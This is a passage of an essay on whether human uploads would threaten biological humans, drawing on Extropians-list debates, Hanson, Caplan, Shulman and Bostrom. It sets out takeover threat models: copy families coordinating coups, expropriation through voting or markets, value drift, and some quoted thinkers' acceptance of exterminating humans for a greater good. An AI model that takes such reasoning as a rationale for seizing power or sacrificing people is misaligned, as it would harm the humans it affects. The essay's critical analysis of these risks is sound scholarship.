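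The argument is weakest in moving from one person's hatred to mass killing. A hostile upload would need weapons or factories, and it would face other uploads as fast as itself. It could copy itself to raise an army that shared its grudge exactly, but it would first have to seize enough hardware. Three months after his prediction, Lorrey was much calmer. He thought people would very probably come through the singularity largely unharmed, because he saw it as a long era of accelerating change that had already begun.

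Fear could lead to the same attack even without hatred. In February 1998 Sandberg described a world split between people whose technology was advancing quickly and people who lagged behind. If the laggards could not seriously hurt the leaders, he expected ill feeling but little violence. But terror weapons seem to get easier to make as technology advances, and someone in a remote place might build one with fairly old tools. Goodwill would reduce this risk but not remove it. The leaders might therefore try to grow until nothing could hurt them, or to "neutralise" everyone else through surveillance, subtle brainwashing or extermination. Sandberg thought extermination could be a mistake even for leaders without scruples, because the people just below them might expect to be next.

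The earliest uploads would have good reason to fear humans, who could switch them off and would run their power stations. But attacking humans would be very dangerous for them while they depended on that power. The risk of a pre-emptive attack would probably be highest later, when uploads could maintain their own machines but humans could still destroy them.

### Carelessness and indifference

In Sandberg's example of a posthuman accident, the owner of some cleaning nanites, microscopic robots meant to remove dirt, discovers that they have removed the entire biosphere. He also told Berrie that every evolving system produces parasites and opportunists, so the stray software or "cockroaches" of kindly posthumans could do a lot of damage before their owners noticed.

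An accident that damages a whole planet requires tools powerful enough to cause it and an owner who fails to test them properly. High speed would make such accidents more frequent per calendar year. Suppose a careful upload makes one planet-wrecking mistake every million subjective years on average. At 1,000 times human speed, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of making that mistake in any calendar year. A hundred such uploads, acting independently, would have a combined risk of nearly 10 percent a year.

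Those figures assume that every upload has self-replicating machines that could consume the biosphere. Nobody has built such machines, and copying a brain would not provide them. Posthumans would also have a selfish reason to supervise one another, since nanites that dissolved forests might also dissolve computers.

Sandberg mentioned another danger, which he called Eugene's scenario after Leitl. In Sandberg's wording, posthumans might one day decide that carbon-based life was so trivial and simple that nobody needed to preserve it outside virtual reality, or at all. One of Leitl's own posts comes close to this idea. It was part of an exchange that Paul Hughes (not James Hughes, the bioethicist who debated Hanson) started with *Singularity or Holocaust?* (1998). Paul Hughes had read a warning by another member, den Otter, that the powers that be would "crush us like worms". He found it disturbing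 that future life might descend from "criminals" who made Stalin and Hitler look like sandbox bullies.

Leitl preferred the word "incomprehensible". He asked whether Hughes felt like a monster because his kind of life had made a world of self-copying clays or rock-dwelling bacteria impossible. By this comparison, a posthuman could knowingly end humanity and see nothing to regret. Preserving life in virtual reality would not make that decision harmless if Olson is right that a copy of a person is someone else.

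Indifference alone is not a reason to kill. Someone who doesn't care about a beetle has no reason to step on it unless it gets in the way. *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* (Fernhout, 2008) explores what such indifference might mean for humans. Fernhout wrote the essay around 1992 as a graduate student in ecology, after spending nine months visiting Moravec's robot laboratory. It is about intelligent machines and does not discuss uploads in detail. In the worst case he could imagine, humans in the year 10,000 live inside a vast machine civilisation as cockroaches live in cities. The machines sometimes keep human numbers down because people damage equipment, much as rats gnaw through telephone cables, but they usually ignore humans because they have more interesting things to do.

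Fernhout thought machines would have no reason to spend much effort exterminating hydra, brainless pond animals about five millimetres long. This reason for optimism is weaker for humans, because he conceded that they might have more needs in common with intelligent machines. Uploads would also need land and electricity.

The comparison with lower animals also fits uploads badly. Hal Finney (1998), another list member, questioned the analogy that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects, though he called it attractive. Unlike humans, who have no memory of being insects, an upload would remember a human childhood, and its parents or children might still be alive in biological bodies. Uploads would have to change a great deal before human life seemed trivial to them.

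### Competition for land and energy

In his own posts, Leitl more often gives a practical motive. In December 1996 he wrote that humans would have to defend their bit of garden against greedy machines "ready to chew up inhabited planets for breakfast". The following June, when a list member looked forward to a simulated life without physical restraints, Leitl reminded him that the computer would still occupy the physical world, where atoms for circuitry were scarce. He added that somebody might want the ground under a person's feet and the matter in her body, and he dismissed the idea that humans would be the ones to pull the plug. A year later he argued that humanity would have no chance to adapt, because virtual species could pass through generations in microseconds and rearrange physical things in minutes or hours.

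In late 1998 Wolfkin summed up a similar argument as "upload or else". It requires only a few aggressive competitors. Another member, Shaun, had questioned Yudkowsky's forecast that by 2050 at the latest the solar system would contain nothing recognisably human, because Shaun doubted that everyone would want to upload. Wolfkin agreed that most people probably never would, but said that staying biological would not save them. Wolfkin expected minds only ten times faster than human ones to be extraordinarily competitive. If even a small percentage of transhumans (people partway to becoming posthuman) set out to compete for the Earth's resources, Wolfkin argued, all humans and some of the other transhumans would lose.

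Uploads could rob biological humans, but ordinary trade could also ruin some of them. Each year, a hectare of good farmland produces about eight tonnes of wheat, worth very roughly $1,600. A solar farm on the same hectare might produce 700 megawatt-hours, worth $35,000 at five cents a kilowatt-hour. The cost of panels and the limited demand for power stop farmers from switching all their land today. If uploads bought every kilowatt-hour on offer, farmers would convert more land to solar and food prices would rise. This would make landowners rich but could leave people who owned nothing unable to buy enough food.

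Secure property rights would not be enough to protect every human. Rights in land, like the rights in computing time that Eckersley and Sandberg considered important for safety, would protect a farmer who wanted to keep her fields, but not a city tenant who could no longer afford bread.

The weakest part of Wolfkin's version is its assumption that nobody stops the aggressive minority. The other transhumans would be fast too, and some of them would also lose, so they would have a motive to resist. Wolfkin's timetable was also wrong, since it relied on self-replicating nanotechnology that seemed to be 5 to 20 years away and that nobody has built yet. The market version depends on uploads finding farmland cheaper to use than deserts, oceans or space.

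Uploading might not protect people from this competition either. Leitl thought biological humans could not last even halfway through a "Darwinian Singularity", but he also did not see how uploads could survive it virtually unchanged. Yudkowsky likewise expected mildly enhanced people to share everyone else's fate once far greater powers appeared. If they were right, people would have to upload and then keep redesigning themselves to stay competitive.

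Some list members hoped that trade would give posthumans a reason to help humans catch up. Paul Hughes objected that nanotechnology could make the leading posthumans self-sufficient. They would then have no economic reason to keep everyone else around, and would see other people as competitors and possible threats. He did think they might get bored. If the English nobility of the sixteenth century had killed off the rest of Europe, he wrote, few people would have been left to tell new stories or write new plays. But he admitted that a program generating endless novelty might also replace people in that role.

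### How long there would be enough for everyone

In November 1999 Charlie Stross, now known as a science-fiction novelist, questioned the paranoia about uploads. He argued that if Moravec was right about how much computing a human mind needs, there would at first be more than enough computing power for everyone. Uploads would compete with biological humans only after expanding far beyond what one human mind could use. Stross expected this to take time, possibly many years.

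He is right about the start of the period if hardware becomes as efficient as Hanson assumed. At 16 watts each, eight billion uploads would need 128 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of the 20 terawatts (trillions of watts) that humanity uses now. With hardware like today's, there would be a shortage almost immediately, because each upload would need five megawatts and the world's entire energy supply could run only four million of them.

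The length of the safe period depends on how fast the upload economy grows. Stross gave no growth rate, so the figures below are a separate rough test of his claim. If energy use starts at E₀ and doubles every T years, the time it takes to reach E is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{E}{E_0}.$$

| Stage | Power | Doublings from 20 TW | Time if use doubles yearly | Time if use doubles monthly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
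| Waste heat from fusion or similar sources warms the Earth about two-thirds as strongly as doubled carbon dioxide | 1,300 TW | 6 | 6 years | 6 months |
| Solar panels of 25 percent efficiency cover all land | 7,000 TW | 8.5 | 8.5 years | 8.5 months |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 TW | 13 | 13 years | 13 months |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ TW | 44 | 44 years | 44 months |

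If energy use grew 2 percent a year, it would take about 450 years to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and Stross would clearly be right. If it doubled every year, biological humans would be in serious trouble within about eight years. If it doubled every month, as in Hanson's faster forecasts, that would happen in less than nine months. Uploads would probably start with far less than 20 TW, but starting with a thousandth of that adds only ten doublings. These estimates assume steady growth. A shortage of factories, metals or building sites could slow it at any point, and no known industry could cover the continents with solar panels in nine months.

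Stross said his argument depended on how complex the brain is. Scientists did not know how the brain stores long-term memories, and if important computation takes place inside each neuron, estimates of its complexity could be too low by ten or twelve orders of magnitude. At ten orders of magnitude, each upload would need 160 gigawatts instead of Hanson's 16 watts, and today's energy supply would run only 125 uploads. A population explosion would then not be a concern until hardware had improved enormously.

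Uploads might also leave Earth. Sandberg disagreed with Leitl's claim that biology could not last, because posthumans might find Earth inconvenient, with too little energy and too much gravity and oxygen, and consume carbon-rich asteroids instead. In the long run, they would lose almost nothing by sparing the planet, since Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If uploads could use all the rest and their economy doubled every month, about two milliseconds of growth would make up for the sunlight they left to Earth.

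But uploads would start on Earth. In the table, they could fill its land 35 doublings before they used the whole Sun, and during that time nearby farmland might be cheaper to use than an asteroid. Moving into space would not end competition permanently. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, explains that if nothing travels faster than light, the resources within reach grow at most with the cube of time. A population that keeps growing exponentially will eventually outgrow them.

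Sandberg also used mathematics to ask whether fast-growing leaders would attack slower people or just stop dealing with them. His long post of February 1998 contains this model:

$$\frac{dY_n}{dt} = kY_n + l\left(\sum_i Y_i - NmY_n\right)$$

Y_n is how advanced player n is, and N is the number of players. Each player grows at rate k by its own efforts, l measures how easily advances spread, and m is the cost of sharing them. The gap between any two players grows at the rate k − lmN, so it widens when m is low. Leaders gain from contact as long as the expression in brackets is positive. If it turns negative, they lose nothing by breaking contact, but would lose something by removing the others. Sandberg concluded that such leaders would find it easier to leave.

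The model is more encouraging about inequality than Sandberg realised. He looked at the absolute gap between players, but the average level grows faster than that gap whenever ideas spread at all. The ratio between any two players therefore moves towards one, and a leader who starts ten times ahead ends up ahead by only a small percentage. This result depends on everyone having the same k, which seems unlikely if some players think 1,000 times faster than others. The model also leaves out land. If humans occupy something the leaders want, the leaders would lose it by breaking contact. Sandberg himself wrote that everyone's long-term fate would depend on questions about resources.

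### Sacrifice for a greater good

Posthumans might also kill humans because they thought it was right. Sandberg told Berrie that very rational beings would probably be "good" in some sense, but their goodness could have unpleasant consequences for lesser beings. He imagined them apologizing that they had to convert all the solar system's mass into a device to prevent a disaster in this part of the galaxy. They would first upload everyone to an emulated Earth.

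Disasters that only destroying the Earth could prevent are presumably rare, and this is the weakest part of the scenario. But much smaller emergencies could lead to the same decision if uploads greatly outnumbered humans. Suppose there were a trillion uploads and eight billion biological humans, and some threat had a 1 percent chance of killing every upload. The expected loss would be ten billion lives. If the only way to remove the threat also killed all the humans, an upload that counted every life equally and chose the smaller expected loss would accept the trade, even if it felt no contempt for humans.

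An upload who believed that people have rights nobody may trade away would refuse to sacrifice them. Bostrom's FAQ leans toward this view, saying transhumanists hold that people are not disposable and that it would be wrong to let existing people die "unnecessarily" to replace them with better ones. But Sandberg's posthumans could reply that the deaths were necessary.

A few people were prepared to accept that biological humans might be expendable. In a message that Paul Hughes quoted in December 1998, Yudkowsky said he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself, but would accept a superintelligence's judgement that extermination was right. Goertzel reports in *The Extropian Creed* that Moravec compared the people left behind to the second stage of a rocket.

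### How an upload's values could drift

Most uploads would begin with roughly the values of ordinary people and care about at least some biological humans. Competition among copies could change the values of the whole population, as Hanson argued. Even without competition, a single upload could undergo value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about.

One cause would be deliberate self-modification. Bostrom's FAQ lists control over one's own desires, moods and mental states among the things many transhumanists want. An upload whose work suffered whenever she read about hungry humans might reduce her distress slightly, find that she worked better, and later reduce it again, perhaps approving of every change. Suppose she makes one such change every subjective month, and each removes 1 percent of her remaining concern for humans. At 1,000 times human speed, she makes about 33 changes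 in a calendar day and keeps 72 percent of her original concern. After a week she has 10 percent, and after a month almost none.

Changes could also have unintended effects. In November 1997 Alex Tseng wrote that uploading would be great provided people first eliminated their destructive, "reptilian" tendencies. Sandberg, who was then working in neuroscience, replied that nobody could just remove that part of the brain, because motivation, attention and wakefulness depend on it, and proposed refining it instead. An upload who tried to delete her aggression might therefore also damage motives that made her reliable, including her affection for particular people.

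Speed could cause an upload to drift even if she never edited herself. At 1,000 times human speed, she would live about 2.7 years in one calendar day and 1,000 years in a calendar year. She would find slower people dull, so she would probably spend nearly all her time with other fast uploads, and they would develop their own customs, jokes and moral disputes. English speakers today need training to read the English of 1,000 years ago, and fast uploads could grow that far apart from their relatives in one calendar year.

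Uploads' values would not necessarily drift towards cruelty. An upload with centuries to think might become more compassionate, and one who distrusted her own changes could run an old backup and ask its opinion. In 1999 Sandberg answered a critic who assumed that posthumans would ruin the natural world. He wrote that people who gave up their biological bodies would not have to wipe out the biosphere, and that he wanted to preserve it and extend it to other worlds.

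Competition is more likely to push uploaded minds in a harmful direction. Carl Feynman pointed out that human instincts come from the conditions in which human minds evolved, and that posthuman minds would come from a new contest between designs. Some designs might spread because people found them attractive and rebuilt themselves to match. Others might spread by force, rebuilding unwilling people or seizing their resources to make more copies. Posthumans could all be saints or could combine "the powers of gods with the morals of bacteria", depending on which strategy worked best.

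### The Transhumanist FAQ's answer

*The Transhumanist FAQ*, published by the World Transhumanist Association, addresses whether posthumans would threaten people who are not augmented. Bostrom's answer is mostly reassuring. He accepts that one group could always decide that another is fit for slavery or slaughter, but says modern societies restrain such groups with laws and institutions, which already work among people of very unequal abilities. His example is that the tallest 90 percent of the population don't unite to enslave the shortest tenth, although in principle they could.

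Bostrom also doubts that humanity would split into two hostile species. He thinks a continuum of people with different enhancements is more likely, and that a pact among the enhanced to attack "the naturals" is better suited to fiction than to forecasting. He is more concerned about discrimination and inequality. He does, however, think that anyone who wants to create, or become, a being that could take over the planet would have an obligation to ensure that it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies.

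Height is a poor comparison for uploading. Tall people need short people as workers, customers and relatives, and no tall person can make a million copies of himself. Copies of one upload would share memories and values, so they could agree on a plan far more easily than the tallest 90 percent of humanity could. There might also be fewer intermediate cases between enhanced and unenhanced people than Bostrom expected. Genetic changes and implants can alter people by small degrees, but under scan-and-copy a mind runs either on neurons or on a computer.

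Law enforcement is a more convincing answer to hatred than to the other dangers. Police and courts can punish murderers, and they might reassure people who would otherwise attack out of fear. They do less to prevent carelessness, because an upload who releases badly tested machines may break no law until it is too late. Posthumans who believed that killing humans would save far more lives might be willing to break the law to do it. Uploads could also outbid humans for land without breaking any law.

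Bostrom's point about exponential population growth also applies to biological humans living alongside uploads, though he does not make that connection himself. The humans would be in more danger than the uploads, because an upload with too little income could run more slowly or wait in storage, while a human has to eat every day.

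## What could keep the peace between uploads and humans

In his 1994 article, Hanson compared an upload revolt to two other possibilities. Today's children might grow up, take over, and refuse to repay their student loans or pay for Social Security, or short people might rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. Few people worry about either, although Hanson thought that many groups in most societies could seize power if their members coordinated. He expected uploads to show the same restraint, provided that humans treated them well.

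### Why short people do not kill tall people

A short person who joined a massacre of tall people would help prove that a large group can get away with killing a smaller one. The next victims might be blond people, and after them a group he belongs to. He would also lose some of his best friends, who are tall. Hanson contrasted this with conflicts between groups that live largely separate lives, such as wars between neighbouring nations, rebellions by ethnic minorities against governments run by other ethnicities, and uprisings by slaves and segregated classes against their masters.

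He therefore advised humans to let uploads live and work among them, and to trade with, lend to and borrow from them through the same institutions. He warned against banishing uploads to space, the seas or "the attic" to avoid shocking people. He also thought it unwise to tax uploads especially heavily or make them property by law. He wanted uploading to arrive sooner because computers would keep improving during any delay, making the eventual change more sudden and war more likely.

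Humans may not take this advice. Caplan argues in an Econlib post that most people and their legal systems would not see uploads as human, because empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another. Slavery might also be profitable. In an earlier exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson says that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. Caplan replies that the research behind this concerns workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists did complex work quickly while fearing for their lives. If Caplan is right, each slave owner would profit from a practice that makes revolt more likely, while everyone else shared the danger, so owners would have little reason to stop unless the law made them.

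Even well-treated uploads might not live as peacefully with humans as short people do with tall people. Short people are bad at conspiring, live next door to tall people, and depend on them for work and company, which might not be true of uploads.

### Conspiracies of copies

Big conspiracies tend to fail because somebody talks. If each member of a plot independently has a 1 percent chance of going to the police, a plot of 100 people stays secret about 37 percent of the time, and one of 1,000 almost never does. But 1,000 newly made copies of one person would nearly all make the same decision, so their plot might stay secret 99 percent of the time.

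Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour copy families that act as single agents. He calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group could use short-lived copies, like the spurs in *The Age of Em*, each made from a version of a worker saved when she was most alert. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold.

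The same technique would preserve loyalty. Copies' values might change as they gained experience, so the group could test one saved version thoroughly, let each copy work for a short time, and then replace it with a fresh copy of that version. A family could staff an army, a civil service and a police force this way, even with one officer for every other resident.

An example from Shulman suggests that uploading could have major military consequences, although Hanson saw no clear ones. Hanson recognised that soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, but regarded this as just another case of cheap labour. In Shulman's example, two powers can each destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would find this a terrible prospect, but a superorganism would lose only copies, which it could replace as it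 built new hardware. If its hardware doubled every month, it would recover fully in a little over three months. Biological humans living on its territory would have no backups, so the threat of retaliation would protect them much less than it does now.

Hanson replied on his blog, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that evolution and human organisations achieve close agreement on values within a brain or a team, but much less within a species or a nation. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. A family that kept restoring one saved version would also lose its specialists, because the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a copy adapted to that job. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains with fewer resources. He concedes that organisations of uploads might be somewhat larger than human ones, but sees no reason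 for them to span the world.

That is a good reply to the claim that one family of copies would come to rule through productivity alone. It is less reassuring about a coup, which needs only enough people the plotters can trust in the right posts. But the similarity of copies could also protect humans. If an upload would refuse to join a coup, a million fresh copies of her would refuse too, so it would matter a great deal whose copies controlled the weapons.

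The law could give an upload's copies a reason to police one another. In a footnote, Hanson suggests holding all the copies responsible for a crime by any one of them, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the cost. This might deter theft or fraud, but it would not deter a group of copies that expected to win a conflict with humans and write the laws afterwards.

Fear of being next would still keep rival families from robbing each other, but perhaps not from robbing humans. Uploads who robbed humans could tell themselves that only minds running on brains would ever be targets, so no upload would be at risk. Uploads who had retired at slow speeds would have the most reason to worry, because they would live on savings, do no useful work, and occupy hardware that faster minds could use. If a government could take property from idle humans, it could take it from idle uploads too,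 so humans would be safer in a world with many retired uploads.

### Neighbours who think a thousand times faster

If an upload running at 1,000 times human speed sued a human neighbour, a six-month case would last 500 subjective years for the upload. Fast uploads would need their own judges. If their parliament met once every subjective year, it would hold nearly three sessions a day, and no human lawyer could keep up with the new laws unaided. Even if both groups started a calendar year under the same legal code, their laws might have little in common by the end of it.

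Uploads would probably choose to live apart from humans, because fast minds would find humans slow. They would also find long-distance messages slow, so they would probably gather near one another, wherever power and cooling were cheap.

Hanson used a milder version of his 1994 argument in *The Age of Em*. He hoped that ordinary humans could become the "retirees" of the new world. Uploads might be reluctant to rob or kill them if both groups depended on closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if uploads kept many direct ties to humans. On Econlib, Caplan objects that even a small risk would add up quickly at upload speeds. If each upload generation has a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, and about 100 generations pass in a calendar year, the yearly risk is

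$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 39\%.$$

The risk over two years is 63 percent. To get the yearly risk down to 1 percent, the risk per generation would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

Hanson answered that he was offering a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two the em era might last. Caplan then said that his argument implied humans would probably be wiped out after one year. His figures don't go that far, since they give less than an even chance of expropriation in the first year, and humans could be expropriated without being killed. They also assume that each new generation poses the same risk. A custom that has lasted 100 generations may be more likely to survive than a new one, and the later generations might be mostly copies of the same few hundred people. Even so, uploads running at 1,000 times human speed would have to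 keep a promise for 3,000 years of their own history to protect humans for three calendar years.

### Owners and people without capital

Peace would be easier to keep if both sides gained from it. Hanson argued that they could, because the total value of capital should rise as wages fell. He counted land, company shares and the uploads' earning power as capital. Humans who owned a little of everything, including shares in firms that lent money to uploads, could stop working and still grow richer.

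This requires uploads to spend a large share of their wages on repaying loans. Hanson thought competition would make them do so if the law allowed lenders to refuse credit to any upload whose copy had deliberately defaulted. Humans would also need to diversify their wealth in time. He suggested letting people trade fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but expected that some would not bother and would later ask politicians to fix their mistake.

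On Econlib, Caplan found it strange that Hanson called such humans marginalised. He wrote that they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", and that uploads would dominate them no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders. But shareholders are in charge because police and courts would stop the workers from seizing the factory, and in an upload economy, uploads would hold most police and court jobs too.

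Rising share prices do nothing for someone who owns no shares. A person with no wage who needs c a year to live must have capital of at least

$$C = \frac{c}{r},$$

where r is the yearly return. Suppose she needs $20,000. At a 10 percent return, she must own $200,000. If the economy doubled every month and returns were about 830 percent, $2,400 would be enough, provided that the price of food did not soar as well. Giving $2,400 to each of eight billion people would cost about $19 trillion, roughly a sixth of what the world produces in a year. Giving everyone $200,000 would cost $1,600 trillion, about three times all the private wealth in the world. A general handout of shares could therefore work in Hanson's fastest scenario and would be hopeless in a slower one, at least before the economy had grown.

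Hughes's main complaint in Hanson and Hughes (2006) concerned people without capital. He asked Hanson to consider how the scenario would look to the billions who live on a few dollars a day. Although Hughes owned mutual funds, he felt that unaccountable elites were deciding his future. He wanted a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and noted that Moravec had also proposed extending Social Security to everyone as robots took over their jobs. He would have welcomed giving fund shares to people in rich and poor countries. If the economy began to double every couple of weeks, he wanted governments to slow it down.

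Hanson denied that he opposed redistribution. His article had advised politicians, if they came under pressure, to tax uploads and copies and compensate those who lost out, rather than ban copying. This seems to conflict with his warning about especially heavy taxes on uploads, so he presumably had light ones in mind. He also said in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

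He repeatedly asked Hughes whom he would take from and whom he would give to. People could be human or upload, rich or poor, and copied few or many times, which makes eight classes. Members of a huge copy family would be the poorest individuals alive, but the family might count as rich as a unit. Humans would have higher incomes than uploads but would need far more to survive. Hughes answered "rich to poor", regardless of number or physical form. He later admitted that he found it a serious problem whether a family of copies was one very rich individual or "a bazillion" very poor ones.

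Hanson's question was fair, but humans who own nothing have a good claim under almost any answer, since unlike uploads they cannot wait out poverty in storage. A tax on copies also need not make the copies poorer. In the contract lawyer example, copying stops when the wage falls to 20,000 a year, which just covers living costs and interest. A tax of 2,000 per copy would raise that floor to 22,000. Each working lawyer would keep as much as before, and her clients would pay the tax. If clients bought about 2 percent less legal work for each 1 percent rise in price, there would be about 17 percent fewer lawyers, because some copies would never be made. Families that hid their copies would escape the tax.

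Hanson and Hughes came surprisingly close to agreeing about poor humans who refuse to upload. Hanson thought they had a much weaker claim to help if they could switch to a form that cost less to support. Hughes agreed and compared them to future disabled people who turn down a cure, though he worried about a politics that treated everyone who stayed biological as undeserving. The comparison seems unfair to anyone who shares Olson's view that an upload would be a different person from the original. On that view, people who refuse to upload are refusing to die, so they can hardly be said to have chosen poverty.

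### Shared law or shared values

Hanson returned to the problem in *Prefer Law To Values*, a post about robots, where he argues that the most important thing is a law both sides accept as a way to settle disputes. Someone might still prefer neighbours who dislike things that crowding spoils, such as her favourite beach, and who like things that get cheaper when more people buy them. But if her neighbours get what they want mainly through trade, she need not care much what they want.

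Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country in which to retire. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. In a passage in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he adds the condition that robots should keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. A robot that robbed humans would then weaken the law that protected it from other robots. Robots would therefore have reason to fear being next, even without friendship between the two groups.

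*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong essay, describes a system in which a still stronger group is ready to crush any group that tries to dominate the weak. The system works until those who hold most of the power decide to make an exception and crush the humans. According to the essay, today's stability could come from institutions, which might work for any kind of mind, or from human traits such as empathy and conformism. Uploads would begin with both, though value drift could erode the traits.

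Slave-owning societies enforced contracts and property rights among free people for centuries while denying both to slaves. Uploads could deny them to humans without endangering their own property, especially if they had a separate legal code for biological people.

If uploads wanted humans to flourish, humans would be safe even where the law failed, but such values are harder to secure than laws. Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that artificial minds, and every mind those minds created, would always have certain benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson says that enforcing contracts would be far easier and safer, with older generations paying younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks this has often worked. A commenter replied that property ownership is only a social and political convention.

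State pensions illustrate the commenter's point. Retired people cannot force workers to support them. They rely on voters and officials, most of whom love somebody old and expect to be old themselves, which is why Hanson's question about children refusing to pay for Social Security sounds silly. But no upload would expect to become a biological human, so humans would need uploads to defend human pensions out of affection, habit or a strong interest in keeping laws that apply to everyone.

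### Losing control by consent

Uploads might take control without breaking any law. Humans could give them the vote because they were people, hire them because they were cheap, and let them keep what they earned. A court might rule that existing laws against discrimination protected uploads, before any parliament had thought through the consequences. Governments would then find it hard to take those rights back. Even if every decision were fair, humans could end up as a small minority with no say over the laws that kept them alive.

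Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that ordinary democratic principles would give digital minds control over taxes, benefits and property rules once they formed a huge majority. If hardware for each upload cost $1 a year, as Hanson suggests, a candidate could outvote 50 million humans by running 50 million and one copies of himself for a year, at a cost of about $50 million.

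A basic income would have the same problem. If digital minds had as strong a claim to it as humans, they could multiply until the money ran out. Suppose governments promised $10,000 a year to each of eight billion humans, at a cost of $80 trillion. If that money were shared equally with a trillion uploads, each person and upload would get $79. An upload with costs of $1 could use its share to make dozens of copies, while a human with no other income would starve. Shulman and Bostrom add that sharing the money according to benefit would be no better for humans, because a sum that kept a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year. Hughes's remedy therefore needs either his limits on copying or a rule that favours humans.

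To find fair limits, Shulman and Bostrom ask what humans would accept for themselves. If people could turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes, governments would surely restrict reproduction. They might demand a bond to cover each child's needs, or issue a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would presumably stop them from winning elections by buying the most copies, perhaps by making each person share one vote with her copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the same rules could be acceptable for digital minds.

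The science-fiction writer David Brin, who commented on the debate in Hanson and Hughes, expected uploads to regard copying as moral and to resent any owner of the machines who stopped them from doing it. Making copies share one vote could cause resentment too. Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people because they would diverge so quickly, and a copy who had lived apart from her family for 300 subjective years could fairly complain about having only one-millionth of a vote.

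Hughes tentatively suggested a parliament with two chambers, one based on personalities and the other on bodies. If a trillion uploads descended from 1,000 people, eight billion humans would hold nearly all the seats in the first chamber and less than 1 percent in the second. Each side could block the other's bills, so humans could stop hostile new laws, but this would not protect them from uploads who ignored existing laws.

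Denying uploads political rights altogether would be simpler but much harder to justify. An upload would remember being a citizen before her scan. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They allow that some digital minds may differ from humans enough to justify different treatment, but say this reasoning does not apply to whole brain emulations. Uploads would also run the power stations, and denying them rights would create the segregated class that Hanson thought most likely to revolt.

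States already treat their own citizens more generously than foreigners, and people often defend this by saying they owe more to members of their own community. But Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds who worked as administrators, advisers or assistants would also belong to the community. Integrating uploads, as Hanson advises, makes a violent takeover less likely, but it also strengthens their claim to an equal vote, which would eventually give them control peacefully.

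Separate territories would let each side govern itself. Russell Wallace proposed something like this during the debate in Hanson and Hughes. As Hughes understood it, a friendly artificial intelligence in control of the world would give uploads and unmodified humans separate regions and stop them from interfering with each other. Hughes replied that only a legitimate, accountable global authority should enforce such a border, and that outsiders sometimes have good reason to cross one, such as to stop human rights violations. Separation would also make uploads and humans neighbouring nations, which Hanson listed among the groups that go to war.

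### Safeguards that could outlast the gap

Human votes, human courts and personal friendships would protect people best early on, while uploads were few, expensive and not much faster than biological humans. Once uploads outnumbered humans a hundred to one and experienced 1,000 years in each calendar year, humans would need protections that uploads had their own reasons to maintain.

Humans could improve their chances of peace by owning the same kinds of assets as uploads. If all humans lived on a pension fund reserved for biological people, uploads could cancel it without touching their own savings. If humans instead held ordinary shares, bonds and land titles, uploads would find it harder to seize them without alarming every other investor. This would still leave out people who had never owned anything, unless governments gave them shares beforehand.

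It would also help if uploads had to give up very little to spare humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine dividing all resources so that digital minds get 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. Somebody who wanted only to maximise total wellbeing would lose almost nothing by agreeing. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might find the deal at least 90 percent as good as having everything, because the economy would be so large. But in today's economy, 0.01 percent would give each human about $1.50 a year. Humans would need a much larger share at first, because the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold, or double more than 13 times, before 0.01 percent of it matched what humanity produces now.

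Both sides might sign such a deal, but uploads would soon be strong enough to break it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and would design their successors to do the same. They worry that this might resemble engineering children to be obedient. The objection is weaker for uploads, because developers could choose people who already keep their promises, without altering anyone's values.

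Those people might still change over thousands of subjective years. Shulman's partial solution is to restore guards regularly from a saved version, so that the hundredth generation would be as committed as the first and Caplan's risk would not recur with each one. Shulman would also form inspection teams from several rival families of copies to keep any one family from abusing its position. The inspectors would watch one another and could send only short, public messages. Regular restoration would also stop them from carrying a country's secrets home. Humans could take part by appointing uploads they trusted.

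A police force of uploads could match other uploads in speed and number, which human police could not. Shulman warns that it could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Humans would have to choose its members and rules while uploads were still few and slow, and might not get a chance to correct a mistake.

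## Whether an uploaded human would be safer than an artificial intelligence

A police force of trustworthy uploads could protect humans only if uploads were the most powerful minds. An artificial intelligence might become that powerful first, and some extropians thought it should. In July 1999 Yudkowsky, then 19, and den Otter argued on the Extropians list about which to build. Yudkowsky wanted a self-improving AI as soon as possible, while den Otter wanted to hold AI back until people could upload themselves. Neither man expected superhuman minds to be fond of humans.

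Den Otter called Yudkowsky's plan "reckless to the point of being suicidal", because an AI might use people's atoms for something else. He wanted researchers to concentrate on uploading and then upload everyone on the project at once, so that nobody could get ahead of the rest. Some of them might later choose to raise other people to their level. He would have turned to AI only if everything else failed.

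### The timetable

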